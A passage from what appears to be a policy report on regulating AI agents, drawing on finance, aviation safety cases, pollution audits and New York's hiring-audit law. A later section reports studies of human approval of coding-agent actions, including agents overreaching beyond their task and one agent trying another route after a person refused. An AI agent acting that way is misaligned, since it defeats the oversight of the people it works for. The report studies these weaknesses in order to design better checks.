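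Such incidents are still too few and too varied to give reliable failure rates. Offshore engineers can use decades of records to estimate how often a type of valve leaks, whereas an AI developer may replace its model before it has a year of data. There is also no settled theory that connects a model's design to its behaviour in the way that the theory of metal fatigue connects repeated stress to cracking. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control, and that companies' safety claims are too imprecise for anyone to verify or disprove. Cotra recommends that outside investigators concentrate on producing and publishing new evidence before the industry tries to audit formal safety cases.

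Feakins and colleagues think part of the problem is that AI researchers have borrowed the name "safety case" without enough of the engineering behind it. Many AI safety cases argue that a finished model is safe because tests found no dangerous behaviour. An aircraft manufacturer also has to show how it identified and reduced hazards throughout design, and it keeps the case up to date until the aircraft is retired. Without that work, a safety case can become what engineers call "paper safety", a document that confirms a decision already made. OpenAI's attention to training partly meets this objection, but it doesn't supply the missing data or theory.

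The developer also writes the case, and it earns money if the case is accepted. Even an honest author tends to look for evidence that supports the conclusion. The official review of a fatal 2006 crash found this weakness in the safety case for the RAF's Nimrod aircraft. DeepMind's reviewers tried to counter it by setting out to show that the system was unsafe. That takes time and skilled people, who have to be paid. In Britain, HSE charges offshore operators for the hours its inspectors spend assessing their safety cases.

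## Principles-based regulation and the evidence from finance

An offshore operator in Britain must keep risk "as low as reasonably practicable", but the regime that sets this principle also demands a detailed safety case. Britain's Financial Services Authority (FSA), which supervised banks, insurers and brokers from 2001 to 2013, gave principles a much larger role. Its rulebook opened with eleven Principles for Businesses, which required firms, among other things, to act with integrity, use due skill, care and diligence, organise their affairs responsibly and treat their customers fairly.

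*Forms and Paradoxes of Principles Based Regulation* (Black, 2008) lists four reasons the UK's Financial Services Authority gave for relying on principles. Detailed rules had not stopped firms from selling people unsuitable products. Principles would last longer in a fast-changing market, and senior managers would find them easier to understand. Principles would also discourage firms from obeying the letter of a rule while defeating its purpose.

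A case against Citigroup shows the appeal of principles. Five traders in the bank's London office used a program to place sell orders for government bonds on several European markets at once. They sold €12.9 billion within seconds, then bought back €3.8 billion at lower prices. The trades disrupted markets for several days but broke no specific rule, because nobody had imagined the strategy. In 2005 the FSA used two principles, on due care and on responsible organisation, to fine Citigroup £4 million and take back its £9.96 million profit. The same principles would have applied if an AI agent had devised the trades, although the FSA would still have had to show that the firm was at fault.

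### How "fairly" acquired a meaning

Broad wording can leave people unable to tell what the law requires. Montana once had a speed limit that required drivers only to be "reasonable and prudent". Ford (2010), in *Principles-Based Securities Regulation in the Wake of the Global Financial Crisis*, recounts that the state's Supreme Court found it unconstitutionally vague, and Montana repealed it in 1999. A financial regulator has an advantage over a traffic officer because it deals with the same firms for years and can settle with them what the wording means over time.

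The duty to treat customers fairly shows how much work it takes to put a principle into practice. The FSA turned it into six outcomes, one of which was that any advice should suit the customer's circumstances. It asked firms to prove that they met these outcomes at every stage, from designing a product to handling complaints. Firms had to collect data on their own performance and send mystery shoppers to test their sales staff.

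Some firms offered surveys of satisfied customers as proof that their products were suitable. The FSA rejected this evidence because financial products are hard to understand and a customer may be happy with one that is wrong for her. The two sides could not have settled this disagreement from the word "fairly" alone.

Industry bodies also wrote guidance, which the FSA could formally confirm. A firm could use its compliance with confirmed guidance as a defence, but the FSA would not punish a firm only for taking a different approach. The FSA still had several thousand pages of detailed rules, many of which European law required it to keep.

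Following the detailed rules did not guarantee that a firm had met the principles. British banks had sold millions of people payment protection insurance, which was supposed to cover loan repayments if the borrower lost a job or fell ill. Many buyers did not need it or could never claim on it. When the FSA relied partly on its principles to make banks compensate customers, the banks' trade association went to court, arguing that the specific sales rules should decide the matter. The High Court rejected that argument in 2011, and the banks eventually paid about £38 billion.

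### Principles in the rulebook and principles in practice

Black separates the wording of a rulebook from the way officials use it, and describes four forms of principles-based regulation:

| Form | What it means | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Formal | Broad principles head the rulebook, however officials enforce it | The FSA's eleven principles |
| Substantive | Officials interpret requirements by their purpose, look at results and usually negotiate before they punish | British Columbia's securities regulator, which adopted these habits although its new principles-based law never took effect |
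| Full | Both of the above | The FSA, to an extent |
| Polycentric | Other bodies help to decide what the principles mean | London's junior stock market, where every company must retain an approved adviser who interprets the rules |

A government could therefore copy the FSA's eleven principles without adopting the supervision that gave them meaning. It could also keep a detailed rulebook and apply it flexibly.

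Black also identifies seven paradoxes, several of which would matter for AI agents. The first is that general principles can become precise in practice. The rules of London's junior market set no minimum proportion of shares that a company had to offer the public, but the exchange expected at least 10%. Regular advisers knew this, but a newcomer could not have learned it from the rules. Such expectations save officials time and help them treat firms alike, but they can become detailed, unpublished rules.

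Firms also turn principles into rigid rules. A company that doesn't know what the regulator will accept tends to choose the safest option, which is often whatever its competitors do. The FSA's fairness initiative created a lot of work for consultants, who sold similar systems to many firms. If a regulator once accepted a $500 approval step as "reasonable care" for purchasing agents, every wholesaler might install one, even if some had better safeguards in mind.

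Enforcement is a harder problem. Firms will stop taking principles seriously if the regulator never punishes a breach, but they will demand exact rules to protect themselves if it punishes every honest misreading. The FSA at first said it would not act on a breach of a principle alone, then changed its mind. By 2007/08 such cases made up 44% of its enforcement actions, up from 30% a year earlier, according to Black's *The Rise, Fall and Fate of Principles Based Regulation* (2010).

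Uncertainty also forces a firm's compliance staff to estimate the chance that the regulator will disagree with them, and some consultants advised firms to weigh that risk against the cost of complying. A principle meant to encourage ethical judgement can then lead a firm to calculate how much non-compliance to risk.

Black's last paradox is that principles can help a regulator and a firm to trust each other, but work badly unless some trust already exists. The firm has to believe that the regulator won't reinterpret the principles unfairly after the firm has acted, and the regulator has to believe that the firm is trying to meet the principles' purpose.

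### Northern Rock and the light touch

Northern Rock was a British mortgage bank that depended heavily on short-term borrowing from financial markets. When those markets froze in August 2007, it could not replace this funding, and in September customers queued outside its branches to withdraw their savings. Eighteen months earlier, an FSA panel had decided that the bank deserved the lightest supervision and extended the gap between its major risk reviews from two years to three, according to The CFO's *Risk lessons from the FSA*.

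The FSA's internal auditors found four main failings, according to The Independent: supervisors had not pressed the bank's managers about the weakness of its business model, the supervisors' own managers had not checked their work properly, too few people were assigned to the bank, and the FSA had not made full use of the information it had. The bank was officially under "close and continuous" supervision, but Black writes that supervision was in practice remote and ad hoc, and that the rest of the FSA assumed the bank was being monitored far more than it was.

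The FSA's board blamed the execution and reaffirmed its support for principles, according to Mondo Visione's *UK's Financial Services Authority Moves to Enhance Supervision*. MPA's *Financial services regulator admits Rock failings* reports that the board also said there was no evidence that acceptable supervision would have changed the outcome. A regulator has an obvious interest in both conclusions. The second may still be right, since one bank's supervisors could hardly have prevented the markets from freezing, but they could have asked how the bank would survive a freeze.

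In March 2009, after the banking system had nearly collapsed, the FSA published a wider inquiry, *The Turner Review*. Led by the FSA's new chairman, Adair Turner, it examined how far the crisis had undermined the belief that markets correct themselves. Its summary, in Mondo Visione's *The Financial Services Authority Publishes "The Turner Review"* (2009), attributes the crisis to imbalances in the world economy, financial innovation of little social value, and serious deficiencies in the rules on banks' capital and liquidity, with an "exaggerated faith" in rational markets underlying all three.

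In evidence to Parliament that Black quotes, Turner said more bluntly that supervisors had checked that a bank had the right procedures and left managers to make sensible decisions. Politicians pressed the FSA to be less intrusive, and it feared driving business away from London. The Independent reported that Hector Sants, the FSA's chief executive, admitted it had also been a mistake to vet candidates for senior bank posts for honesty but not competence.

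### Did principles cause the failure?

The FSA kept its eleven principles after the crisis but changed how it supervised large banks. Sants said that a principles-based approach "does not work with individuals who have no principles". The FSA increased its supervisory staff by 30%, brought in economists and began interviewing candidates for important posts, rejecting 25 after 332 interviews. It also raised fines and pursued senior individuals.

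Black's strongest evidence that the principles themselves were not to blame is that the FSA checked retail firms closely under the fairness principle while it treated big banks gently. The difference was largely political, because retail customers vote and have often been victims of mis-selling, whereas an investment bank can threaten to move to New York. Black suggests that the FSA may not have been principles-based *enough*, because it never applied the same intensive methods to supervising banks' financial soundness.

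Ford reaches a similar conclusion and points out that *The Turner Review* barely mentions principles. In Ford's view, the damage came from regulators who handed the details to industry and then did not check them. Checking them requires enough staff, independent information and the expertise to challenge a bank's own models.

The United States had a more rules-based system for trading in shares and bonds, and it fared no better. Many of the riskiest products and institutions were outside the rules altogether. In 2004 the Securities and Exchange Commission also began letting the largest investment banks calculate their capital needs with their own models. The division that oversaw five of these banks had seven staff for the job and went 18 months without completing an inspection. One of the five, Bear Stearns, collapsed in March 2008.

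This comparison shows that principles were not the sole cause of failure, but it doesn't show that they work. The worst American failures came from gaps in the law and from reliance on banks' own models, so they are weak evidence on whether detailed rules, properly enforced, would have done better. Defenders of any failed policy can also blame poor implementation. If principles need a confident, well-staffed regulator with political support in good times, a government that cannot provide one should count that as a disadvantage of choosing them.

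Ford accepts one important exception. Some capital requirements may work better as simple fixed rules, because these limit complexity and save the regulator's resources.

### Banks that measured their own risk

A bank's capital is the part of its funding that comes from shareholders, and it absorbs losses before depositors are affected. Regulators require more of it for risky loans. In simplified form:

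> required capital = 8% × risk weight × size of loan

A bank needs €800,000 of capital for a €10 million loan with a risk weight of 100%. At a weight of 50%, it needs €400,000 and can use the other €400,000 to support more lending.

The international Basel II rules, which took effect in Germany in 2007, gave banks two ways to set the weight. Under the standard approach, an ordinary company loan had a weight of 100% before any allowance for collateral. Under the second approach, the bank estimated the probability that the borrower would default within a year. A formula converted this estimate into a weight, so a lower estimate reduced the capital the bank had to hold.

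*The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2021) tests how accurate those estimates were. It covers 1,603 German banks, 45 of which, mostly large ones, chose to use their own models. These banks moved their loans to the new system one portfolio at a time because supervisors had to approve each model first. During the changeover, the same bank therefore had some loans for which its own estimate determined the capital requirement and others for which it did not.

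| Loans by the 45 banks, 2008–2012 | Estimate determined capital | Estimate did not |
|---|---|---|
| Average estimated probability of default | 1.8% | 2.6% |
| Actual default rate, by year | 2.1% to 3.0% | 1.9% to 2.6% |
| Average interest rate | 8.8% | 7.9% |

The estimates were too low in all five years for loans where they affected capital, and about right or slightly too high for the other loans. If regulators had used actual default rates, the banks would have needed €34.7 billion (76%) more capital for the loans covered by their own models.

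The two groups of loans went to different borrowers, so the table alone can't prove that the capital rules caused the bias. Behn and colleagues therefore looked at companies that borrowed from two of these banks at once, one that had moved its portfolio to the new system and one that had not. Both banks estimated the chance that the same company would default within a year, but the estimate was 22% to 29% lower at the bank where it determined how much capital the bank had to hold. For a typical borrower, that reduced the required capital by roughly an eighth to a sixth.

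Other patterns suggest that incentives caused the bias. It was largest for borrowers with low default probabilities, where a small change in the estimate saved the most capital. Banks that were short of capital gave lower estimates for the same company than banks with plenty. The higher interest rates on these loans suggest that the banks knew the loans were risky.

This does not seem to have been simple fraud, because estimates did not suddenly fall when banks moved existing loans to the new system. The problem was worse among loans made in the year after the reform than among those made the year before. One possible explanation is that once a worse score meant holding more capital, banks had less reason to include unfavorable information in their models, such as a loan officer's doubts about a company's managers.

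Supervisors also required banks to use a model internally for three years before they could win approval for it, and to validate it every year afterwards. The approved models were better than the others at distinguishing companies that would default from those that would not, but a model can rank borrowers well and still underestimate the risk of every one.

The study covers larger loans in one country, and Behn and colleagues accept that other interpretations are possible. They also did not weigh the bias against any benefit from extra lending. But because the study makes its comparison within the same company and year, it is far stronger evidence than a comparison of Britain with America. It also concerns a different fault from vagueness. The requirement was exact, since the rules defined a default probability and supplied the formula, but its weak point was that the bank chose the number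 that went into the formula.

An exact rule for AI agents could fail in the same way. Suppose a regulator lets a firm drop human approval of payments once it estimates that its agent makes fewer than one serious mistake in 10,000. The firm would save money by defining "serious" narrowly or choosing easy test invoices. A vague duty to take reasonable care would at least allow an inspector to question those choices. Under either approach, the remedy is to have someone with no stake in the result measure the error rate, or to limit how much the firm can gain from its own estimate. Later international banking rules did the latter by restricting how far a bank's models can reduce the capital it must hold.

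### The Consumer Duty

The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which succeeded the FSA as conduct regulator, returned to principles on a large scale in July 2023. Its Consumer Duty added a twelfth principle: "A firm must act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers." Firms must act in good faith, avoid causing foreseeable harm and help customers pursue their financial goals. The FCA looks for results in four areas: products, price and value, customers' understanding, and support.

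The Duty refers to "outcomes" but sets no measurable limit for them. The FCA did not say what share of customers must understand a loan agreement, and it judges firms by what was reasonable in the circumstances. The Duty also imposes management duties, requiring firms to monitor their customers' results and boards to review them every year. It came with more than 100 pages of guidance.

The Duty has affected conduct that no specific rule prohibited. St. James's Place, a large British wealth manager, announced in October 2023 that it would remove early-withdrawal charges from most new investments, under pressure from the Duty's fair-value requirement. But the overall effect is hard to measure. Savings rates rose around when the Duty began, but the Bank of England had also raised its interest rate. When the FCA reviewed firms' first board reports in 2024, it found good practice but also weak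 data and too little attention to how different groups of customers fared. Those faults matter more under this kind of duty because a firm's own data are the main evidence of whether it is complying.

Before the Duty began, the FCA estimated that firms would spend between £0.7 billion and £2.4 billion preparing for it. Firms have since complained about uncertainty, especially wholesale firms that do not deal directly with the public. In July 2025 the government asked the FCA to address their concerns, and the FCA promised to consult on changes.

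The FCA has also begun to remove detailed rules that the Duty may have made unnecessary. In July 2025, for instance, it dropped a rule under which a conversation between a mortgage customer and a lender's staff could trigger a requirement for formal advice. But when it asked firms in 2024 which rules it could delete, many were wary of sweeping cuts. They had already paid for systems that followed the old rules, and they valued the certainty those rules gave them, a preference Black had described 16 years earlier.

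### What financial supervisors say about AI agents

Financial supervisors have mostly applied existing duties to AI agents. In September 2025 the FCA said it did not plan extra regulations for AI and would rely on its existing framework, including the Consumer Duty and the rules that make named senior managers responsible for parts of a firm. A bank whose agent moves a customer's savings into an unsuitable account would therefore be responsible much as if an employee had done so. The FCA also offered to help firms test AI systems in live markets under its supervision.

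In 2023 the US Securities and Exchange Commission proposed requiring brokers and investment advisers to eliminate or neutralise conflicts of interest arising from predictive software, but it withdrew the proposal in June 2025. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the industry body that supervises American brokers, holds that its existing rules apply whatever technology a firm uses. In its 2026 oversight report, FINRA warns that AI agents may act without human approval, exceed the authority a user intended or take so many steps that nobody can reconstruct a decision. It suggests that firms consider limiting agents' access, recording their actions and deciding where a person should intervene, but the report creates no new legal requirements.

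Singapore's central bank, which also supervises its financial industry, chose more detailed guidance. It issued general principles on fairness, ethics, accountability and transparency in 2018, and in November 2025 it proposed guidelines on managing AI risk that expressly cover agents. A firm would keep an inventory of its AI systems, assess how much harm each could do and apply controls from development through to retirement, with the board responsible for oversight. This resembles management-based regulation. Such guidelines are not legally binding, but the central bank can consider a firm's failure to follow them when it judges how risky that firm is.

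In January 2026, a committee of British MPs criticised the authorities for a "wait and see" approach to AI. It asked the FCA for practical guidance by the end of the year, but did not ask it to replace its principles. The guidance would cover how consumer protection rules apply to AI and how much a senior manager needs to know about a system to be accountable for the harm it causes.

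## Compliance theatre: how paperwork replaces safety, and what prevents it

Compliance theatre is activity that satisfies a requirement, or appears to, without reducing the risk the requirement is meant to address. For example, a senior manager accountable for a bank's AI agent can prepare for an inspection by finding out whether the agent's controls work, but it is usually quicker to collect documents that suggest they do.

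Several other failures can look the same to an outsider. Suppose a regulator tells the wholesaler to plan against unauthorised payments by its purchasing agent:

| | What the wholesaler does | Does it comply? |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance theatre | Buys a standard plan from a consultant and files it; the staff who run the agent never see it | On paper |
| Fraud | Invents records of reviews that never took place | No, but it lies to appear to |
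| Honest but ineffective safeguard | Trains staff to spot forged invoices, but the forgeries are too good | Yes |
| Plain non-compliance | Writes no plan | No |

The boundaries are not sharp, because an honest safeguard can become theatre. This happens if the wholesaler learns that its trained staff miss most forgeries and keeps the training only because the inspector likes to see it.

### When an empty plan pays

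An inspector rarely sees safety directly. She sees a log, a test score or a plan, and the firm can often produce these for less than it would cost to control the hazard. Suppose real controls would cost the wholesaler $30,000 a year and a convincing plan with nothing behind it costs $5,000 (invented figures). Leaving aside the losses that real controls would save the firm, the empty plan pays when:

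> chance that the inspector recognises an empty plan × penalty < $25,000

With a penalty of $100,000, real controls are cheaper than an empty plan only if inspectors recognise more than a quarter of empty plans. If inspectors check only that a plan exists, they will recognise none, and no penalty will make real controls cheaper.

The type of requirement affects how a firm can comply without making its agent safer. Under a prescriptive rule that a person must approve large payments, an employee can click "approve" 200 times a day without checking the payments and still leave a perfect log. Under an outcome standard, the developer can train its agent on invoices like those in the regulator's test until the agent passes, even if it still fails on real invoices.

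A firm under a management duty may write its plan to satisfy the inspector, with a section on every hazard she is likely to ask about. Under a principle such as "reasonable care", the firm's lawyers collect committee minutes, risk memos and signatures to defend it in court after a loss. That can make the firm less safe if staff stop writing down their doubts for fear that a claimant will read them.

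### The Nimrod safety case

Much compliance theatre involves no such calculation. On 2 September 2006, a British Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in mid-air, killing all 14 people on board. Fuel had most likely overflowed and reached a very hot pipe. Manufacturers had created the danger in stages, fitting the original pipe in about 1969 and modifying the aircraft in about 1979 and 1989.

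The Nimrod had a safety case, completed only the year before the aircraft was lost. BAE Systems, the manufacturer, carried out the first two phases, a Ministry of Defence team carried out the third, and the defence company QinetiQ was the independent adviser. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official inquiry, concluded in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that a careful safety case would have identified the fire risk and prevented the loss.

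The review's executive summary, reprinted as *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, explains how the safety case missed the fire risk from the hot pipe, hazard H73. BAE Systems left 40% of the hazards "open" and 30% "unclassified", and H73 was both. At handover meetings in 2004, the company gave the impression that it had finished the work and deliberately did not reveal how many hazards it had left open. The ministry team then dealt with the remaining hazards itself and rated H73 "tolerable".

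Both the ministry team and QinetiQ could have stopped this. But the ministry team put a fairly junior person in charge and did not read BAE's reports carefully. QinetiQ approved the work without reading any of them. People on all sides assumed that an aircraft with 30 years of service was safe, so they treated the analysis as paperwork. They had a warning in November 2004, when a hot-air duct ruptured in another Nimrod.

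The approvals by the ministry and QinetiQ are a clearer example of theatre than BAE's silence about the open hazards, which was closer to deception. The approvals satisfied a procedure without the checking it was meant to ensure.

In *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, a speech to nuclear engineers, Haddon-Cave (2017) adds that the safety case took four years and cost several hundred thousand pounds. The people who flew and maintained the aircraft had no part in writing it, and very few knew it existed. He found that consultants often padded military safety cases to justify their invoices and give the documents a "thud factor". Auditors tended to check the process behind a safety case rather than its substance.

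An inquiry into one crash can't show how common such safety cases are, but Lord Cullen had heard similar complaints when he investigated the Ladbroke Grove rail crash of 1999. A former railway inspector told him that auditors focused on paper trails and seldom asked whether the safety case itself was adequate.

Haddon-Cave still called safety cases invaluable and wanted the military to keep them. He recommended making them shorter, writing them in-house with a major role for front-line staff, and renaming them "risk cases" to discourage authors from assuming the aircraft is safe.

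### Auditors in Gujarat

A randomised trial in the Indian state of Gujarat provides much stronger evidence about what makes a check work. Factories there with high pollution potential had to hire a private auditor, who visited three times a year, measured the pollution and reported to the state regulator. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to change this arrangement for about half of 473 plants, chosen at random:

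| | Ordinary audits | Reformed audits |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of auditor | By the plant | By lottery |
| Who paid | The plant | A central fund |
| Average fee | About 24,000 rupees | 45,000 rupees |
| Checks on the auditor | Very few | Engineers repeated 20% of the readings, in unannounced visits |
| Reward for accuracy | None | In the second year, between 35,000 and 52,500 rupees per audit, depending on accuracy |

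A proper audit of a textile factory, the most common kind in the trial, cost about 40,000 rupees. An auditor who charged 24,000 had probably not taken all the measurements.

The researchers also sent engineers to repeat some of the ordinary auditors' readings, to check how reliable those auditors were. In 29% of cases, the auditor had reported pollution below the legal limit when it was really above the limit. Many of the false readings were just low enough to comply, which would look less suspicious than a very clean result.

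The reform cut false reports of compliance by 80%. Auditors who worked under both systems at once were more truthful about the plants in the reformed group, so their incentives mattered and the improvement did not depend on finding more honest people.

Pollution also fell, by 0.21 standard deviations. If the plants' readings followed a bell curve, a fall of that size would take a plant from the middle of the ranking to about the 42nd percentile. The dirtiest plants made most of the reductions, and their pollution fell by more than the average. They had the most to fear from an accurate report, because the regulator kept its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit.

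The ordinary system already had safeguards that governments often propose for auditors. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years, limited them to three consecutive years with the same plant, and could disqualify those who filed false reports. It could also close a plant or cut off its electricity. These powers achieved little while the readings were unreliable, and the regulator barely reviewed the reports because it did not believe them.

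The trial tested the changes as a package, so it can't show how much each contributed. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes work best together. With higher pay alone, auditors could still take the money and invent readings, while rechecks would have less effect if plants could still hire auditors known for leniency. Separate, non-experimental evidence suggests that the accuracy bonus helped.

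The reform did not get plants that avoided auditing altogether to start filing audits. Each year, roughly 30% of plants filed none, with no significant difference between the groups.

### New York's hiring audits

Avoidance was the larger problem in New York City, where Local Law 144 has regulated software for hiring and promotion since July 2023. An employer that uses such software must have an independent auditor test it for racial and sex bias every year, post a summary of the results and notify candidates. The audit compares how often the software selects people from different groups:

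> impact ratio = a group's selection rate ÷ the selection rate of the most-selected group

American regulators commonly treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. The city requires employers to publish the ratio but sets no minimum.

*Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) reports that 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers for audits and notices about five months after the law took effect. They found audits from 18 employers and notices from 13. The others had not necessarily broken the law, because it covers software only if the employer relies on its score alone, gives the score more weight than any other factor or lets it overrule other conclusions. Each employer decides whether its own hiring meets one of these conditions. Two firms could use identical software and only one would need an audit, and an outsider cannot tell whether a missing audit is a violation.

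Employers also have a financial reason to stay silent. One violation costs at most $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year, while a published audit may give rejected applicants evidence for a discrimination claim that costs far more.

The audits that employers did publish are less informative than their ratios suggest. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, needed hundreds of hours to find 116 of them, partly because the city keeps no central register and some employers replaced old audits with new ones at the same web address. Most reported ratios did not suggest discrimination under the 0.8 test. But many applicants had not stated their race or sex, and including them could push a ratio below 0.8.

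In an invented example, software selects 50 of 100 men and 42 of 100 women among applicants who state their sex, so the women's selection rate is 0.84 times the men's. Another 50 applicants, 20 men and 30 women, leave the question blank, and the software selects 10 of these men and none of these women. Across all applicants, it selects 60 of 120 men and 42 of 130 women, which lowers the ratio to about 0.65. An auditor who leaves out the blanks can calculate 0.84 correctly and still miss the larger disparity.

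In December 2025, the state comptroller, who audits public bodies, called the city's enforcement ineffective. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), city officials had reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem, while the comptroller's staff reviewed the same 32 companies and found at least 17 potential problems. City officials had not used their own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office.

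Enforcement also depended on complaints, and when the comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's hotline, 75% of the calls never reached the right department. The city has since agreed to most of the comptroller's recommendations, including better handling of complaints and demonstrations of the software where appropriate.

### How often people approve an agent's requests

Requiring a person to approve an agent's important actions is useful only if that person would notice a bad request. The requirement does seem harder to evade than a duty to publish an audit, because the software can block an action until somebody clicks to approve it.

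Coding agents provide the best data, because many of them ask permission before running a command. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approve 97% of these requests. That alone doesn't prove carelessness, since most requests are probably safe. But the same users reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes before starting work, so they are willing to say no when a request gives them something substantial to evaluate.

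Anthropic also tested this directly by paying 1,053 professional testers to work with the agent and replacing one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's automated checker blocked 89% of the same commands, and its performance did not decline over time.

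Anthropic published these results to support making the automated checker the default, so it had an interest in human approval looking poor. The testers also worked in a test environment where none of their own files were at risk, and people might take more care with their employer's money.

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) reports a less extreme result from a separate experiment. Participants who had to approve each action allowed 96 of the 238 requests that went beyond the agent's task. They stopped most of the overreach, but a safeguard that misses about 40% of it is a poor last line of defence. Writing permission policies in advance did not help. In the first randomised sample, participants who did so blocked 25 percentage points less overreach than those who approved each action.

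*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of trouble with agents and files, and finds that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those 105, the user had switched on automatic approval, often to avoid hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the prompt was worded too poorly to give the user enough information to judge. For example, a request to run a file called "setup.py" looks routine, but approving it permits whatever code the file contains.

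Even a careful refusal may not stop an agent. One software practitioner interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) refused several requests, but the agent tried another route, and the practitioner could no longer tell whether the agent was respecting the limit. The study suggests that permission prompts should show whether an action can be undone and give a stronger warning when it can't.

People may supervise better when they choose when to intervene. Experienced users of Anthropic's coding agent approve fewer individual steps but interrupt it more often, according to Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic's Claude Code*. This suits work a programmer can undo, but it would not help a wholesaler whose money has already left the account.

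These results are evidence against requiring approval of every step, and they give more support to reserving approval for a few consequential decisions. An employee who sees five large payments a day, each with the supplier's history and the original order, has a much better chance of noticing a forgery than one who sees 200 bare amounts, although both would produce the same log under the wholesaler's $500 rule.

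### Developers' safety frameworks

The largest AI developers publish safety frameworks, which describe the tests and safeguards they intend to apply as their models become more capable. Because a framework is a public promise as well as a management plan, outsiders can compare it with what the company does.

The comparison is often difficult because the company controls both the wording and the records. In 2023 Google and other developers promised the White House they would publish reports on significant new public releases. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 but did not publish the model card, which summarises its safety tests, until some weeks later. Google said the first release was experimental. Like New York's employers, it decided whether its own product was in scope.

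A company that publishes its report late may still have run the tests. It is harder to establish whether the safety work affected the decision to release, as DeepMind's outside reviewers found with the same model. A reviewer would need the dates of the tests and of the decision, the result that would have stopped the release, and a record of who could stop it.

### Whether prescriptive rules cause more theatre

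Like Schuett and colleagues, supporters of flexible regulation often argue that specific rules can encourage box-ticking. This is plausible because a firm that only has to complete a checklist has no legal reason to ask whether the items on it matter, but it must at least think about hazards if it has to find them itself.

But people produced empty paperwork under every style of regulation. The duty to produce a safety case for the Nimrod aircraft left managers wide freedom over method, and the result was one of the best-documented examples of compliance theatre. Gujarat's plants had measurable pollution limits, but auditors reported false numbers. New York's law specifies the calculation in detail, but employers escaped it mainly because it loosely defines the software it covers. British firms offered customer satisfaction surveys as proof that they met the fairness principle.

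People studied several of these cases because something had gone wrong, so the cases cannot show which style produces the most theatre. A fair comparison would require measuring both paperwork and risk at similar firms under different styles.

The more useful distinction may be between inspecting a safeguard and inspecting a record of it. An inspector can test whether a payment system refuses to send more than $500, but an approval log shows only that somebody clicked. The same prescriptive rule can produce both. Inspectors at the Boar's Head plant found the dirt because they looked at the equipment itself. Flexible duties tend to produce more documents that need interpretation, so they may allow more compliance theatre unless inspectors are skilled enough to assess more than the documents.

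### Making the checks real

The Gujarat trial supports barring firms from choosing or paying their own auditors. The extra fee was about 21,000 rupees per audit, or roughly $400. A regulator of AI agents could similarly assign auditors by lottery and pay them from a levy on deployers.

Independence alone is not enough. QinetiQ worked for the ministry, not for BAE Systems, and still approved reports it had not read. In Gujarat, an auditor who made up a pollution reading risked having an engineer repeat the measurement within a couple of weeks. The equivalent for a safety case would be a second reviewer who independently examines a random sample of the first reviewer's work. Accuracy would be harder to reward, though, because two reviewers can reasonably disagree about an argument, while two readings of the same pollution should agree.

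Human approval of payments is easier to recheck. An inspector could slip 20 forged invoices into the wholesaler's ordinary work over a few weeks, with payment on them blocked, and require staff to catch at least ten. An employee who catches 80% of forgeries would almost always pass. One who catches 13.6%, like Anthropic's testers, would pass about once in 10,000 attempts. This takes far fewer trials than proving that an agent almost never fails, because the inspector only has to detect a large difference in catch rates. She must keep the timing secret, or staff will be unusually alert during the test.

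The case for using incident data is less direct. A duct rupture in another aircraft gave the Nimrod's safety team evidence against its assumptions, but nobody used it to reopen the analysis. A regulator could require the wholesaler to report every unauthorised payment, and could then compare the reports with the plan. If the plan rates forged invoices as unlikely and the firm has paid eleven of them, the plan is wrong. Firms will hide incidents if each report brings a fine, so it would make more sense to punish concealment and failure to revise the plan.

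The calculation about the wholesaler's $5,000 document supports penalties for empty plans, but the Gujarat example shows that even a severe penalty achieves little without reliable information. Inspectors would also need a practical way to tell whether a plan is empty. They could ask the staff who run the agent to explain its controls, or they could switch off a control to see whether anyone notices. They could also look for unresolved hazards. An inspector could have rejected the Nimrod's safety case by counting its open hazards, without any technical knowledge of the fuel pipes.

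## How each style affects innovation in safety techniques

An inspector can find out whether the wholesaler's payment controls work, but somebody still has to invent better ones. People who complain that regulation stifles innovation usually mean that it delays products or makes them more expensive. Regulation can have a different effect on how quickly people invent safeguards.

### Products and safeguards

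American medical devices show the difference. The FDA sorts them into three classes by risk, with the strictest requirements in Class III. *Regulating the Innovators* (Rogers, 2025) compared types of device that the FDA had moved to a lower class with similar types that it had not moved. When devices such as soft contact lenses moved from Class III to Class II, patents on them more than doubled, but patents that emphasised safety showed no reliable change. When lower-risk devices such as ventilator tubing moved from Class II to Class I, which generally requires no review before sale, the overall rise in patents was smaller and less certain. But the chance that a type of device had at least one patent emphasising safety in a given year roughly doubled, and reported hospitalisations fell by more than 60%.

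Rogers attributes this mainly to a change in legal risk. FDA clearance had given firms a defence when a device injured someone, and they lost that defence when their devices moved to Class I. The safety gains were concentrated among larger firms, which could not escape a judgment through bankruptcy. A later round of deregulation left firms' liability unchanged and did not detectably improve safety.

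Liability therefore seems to have encouraged safety inventions that the approval process had not. But these were established devices that mostly failed in known ways, whereas AI agents have been in wide use for only a few years. Rogers estimates that moving a type of device from Class II to Class I would be expected to make it less safe unless the type is at least about 63 years old.

### What a better method is worth to a firm

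Suppose the wholesaler pays $30,000 a year for staff to approve its agent's large payments. A software company then invents an automatic checker that costs $20,000 a year and reduces the expected losses to customers from $25,000 a year to $10,000. (These figures are invented.) The wholesaler's gain from switching depends on what the law requires:

| Requirement | Yearly gain from switching to the checker |
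|---|---|
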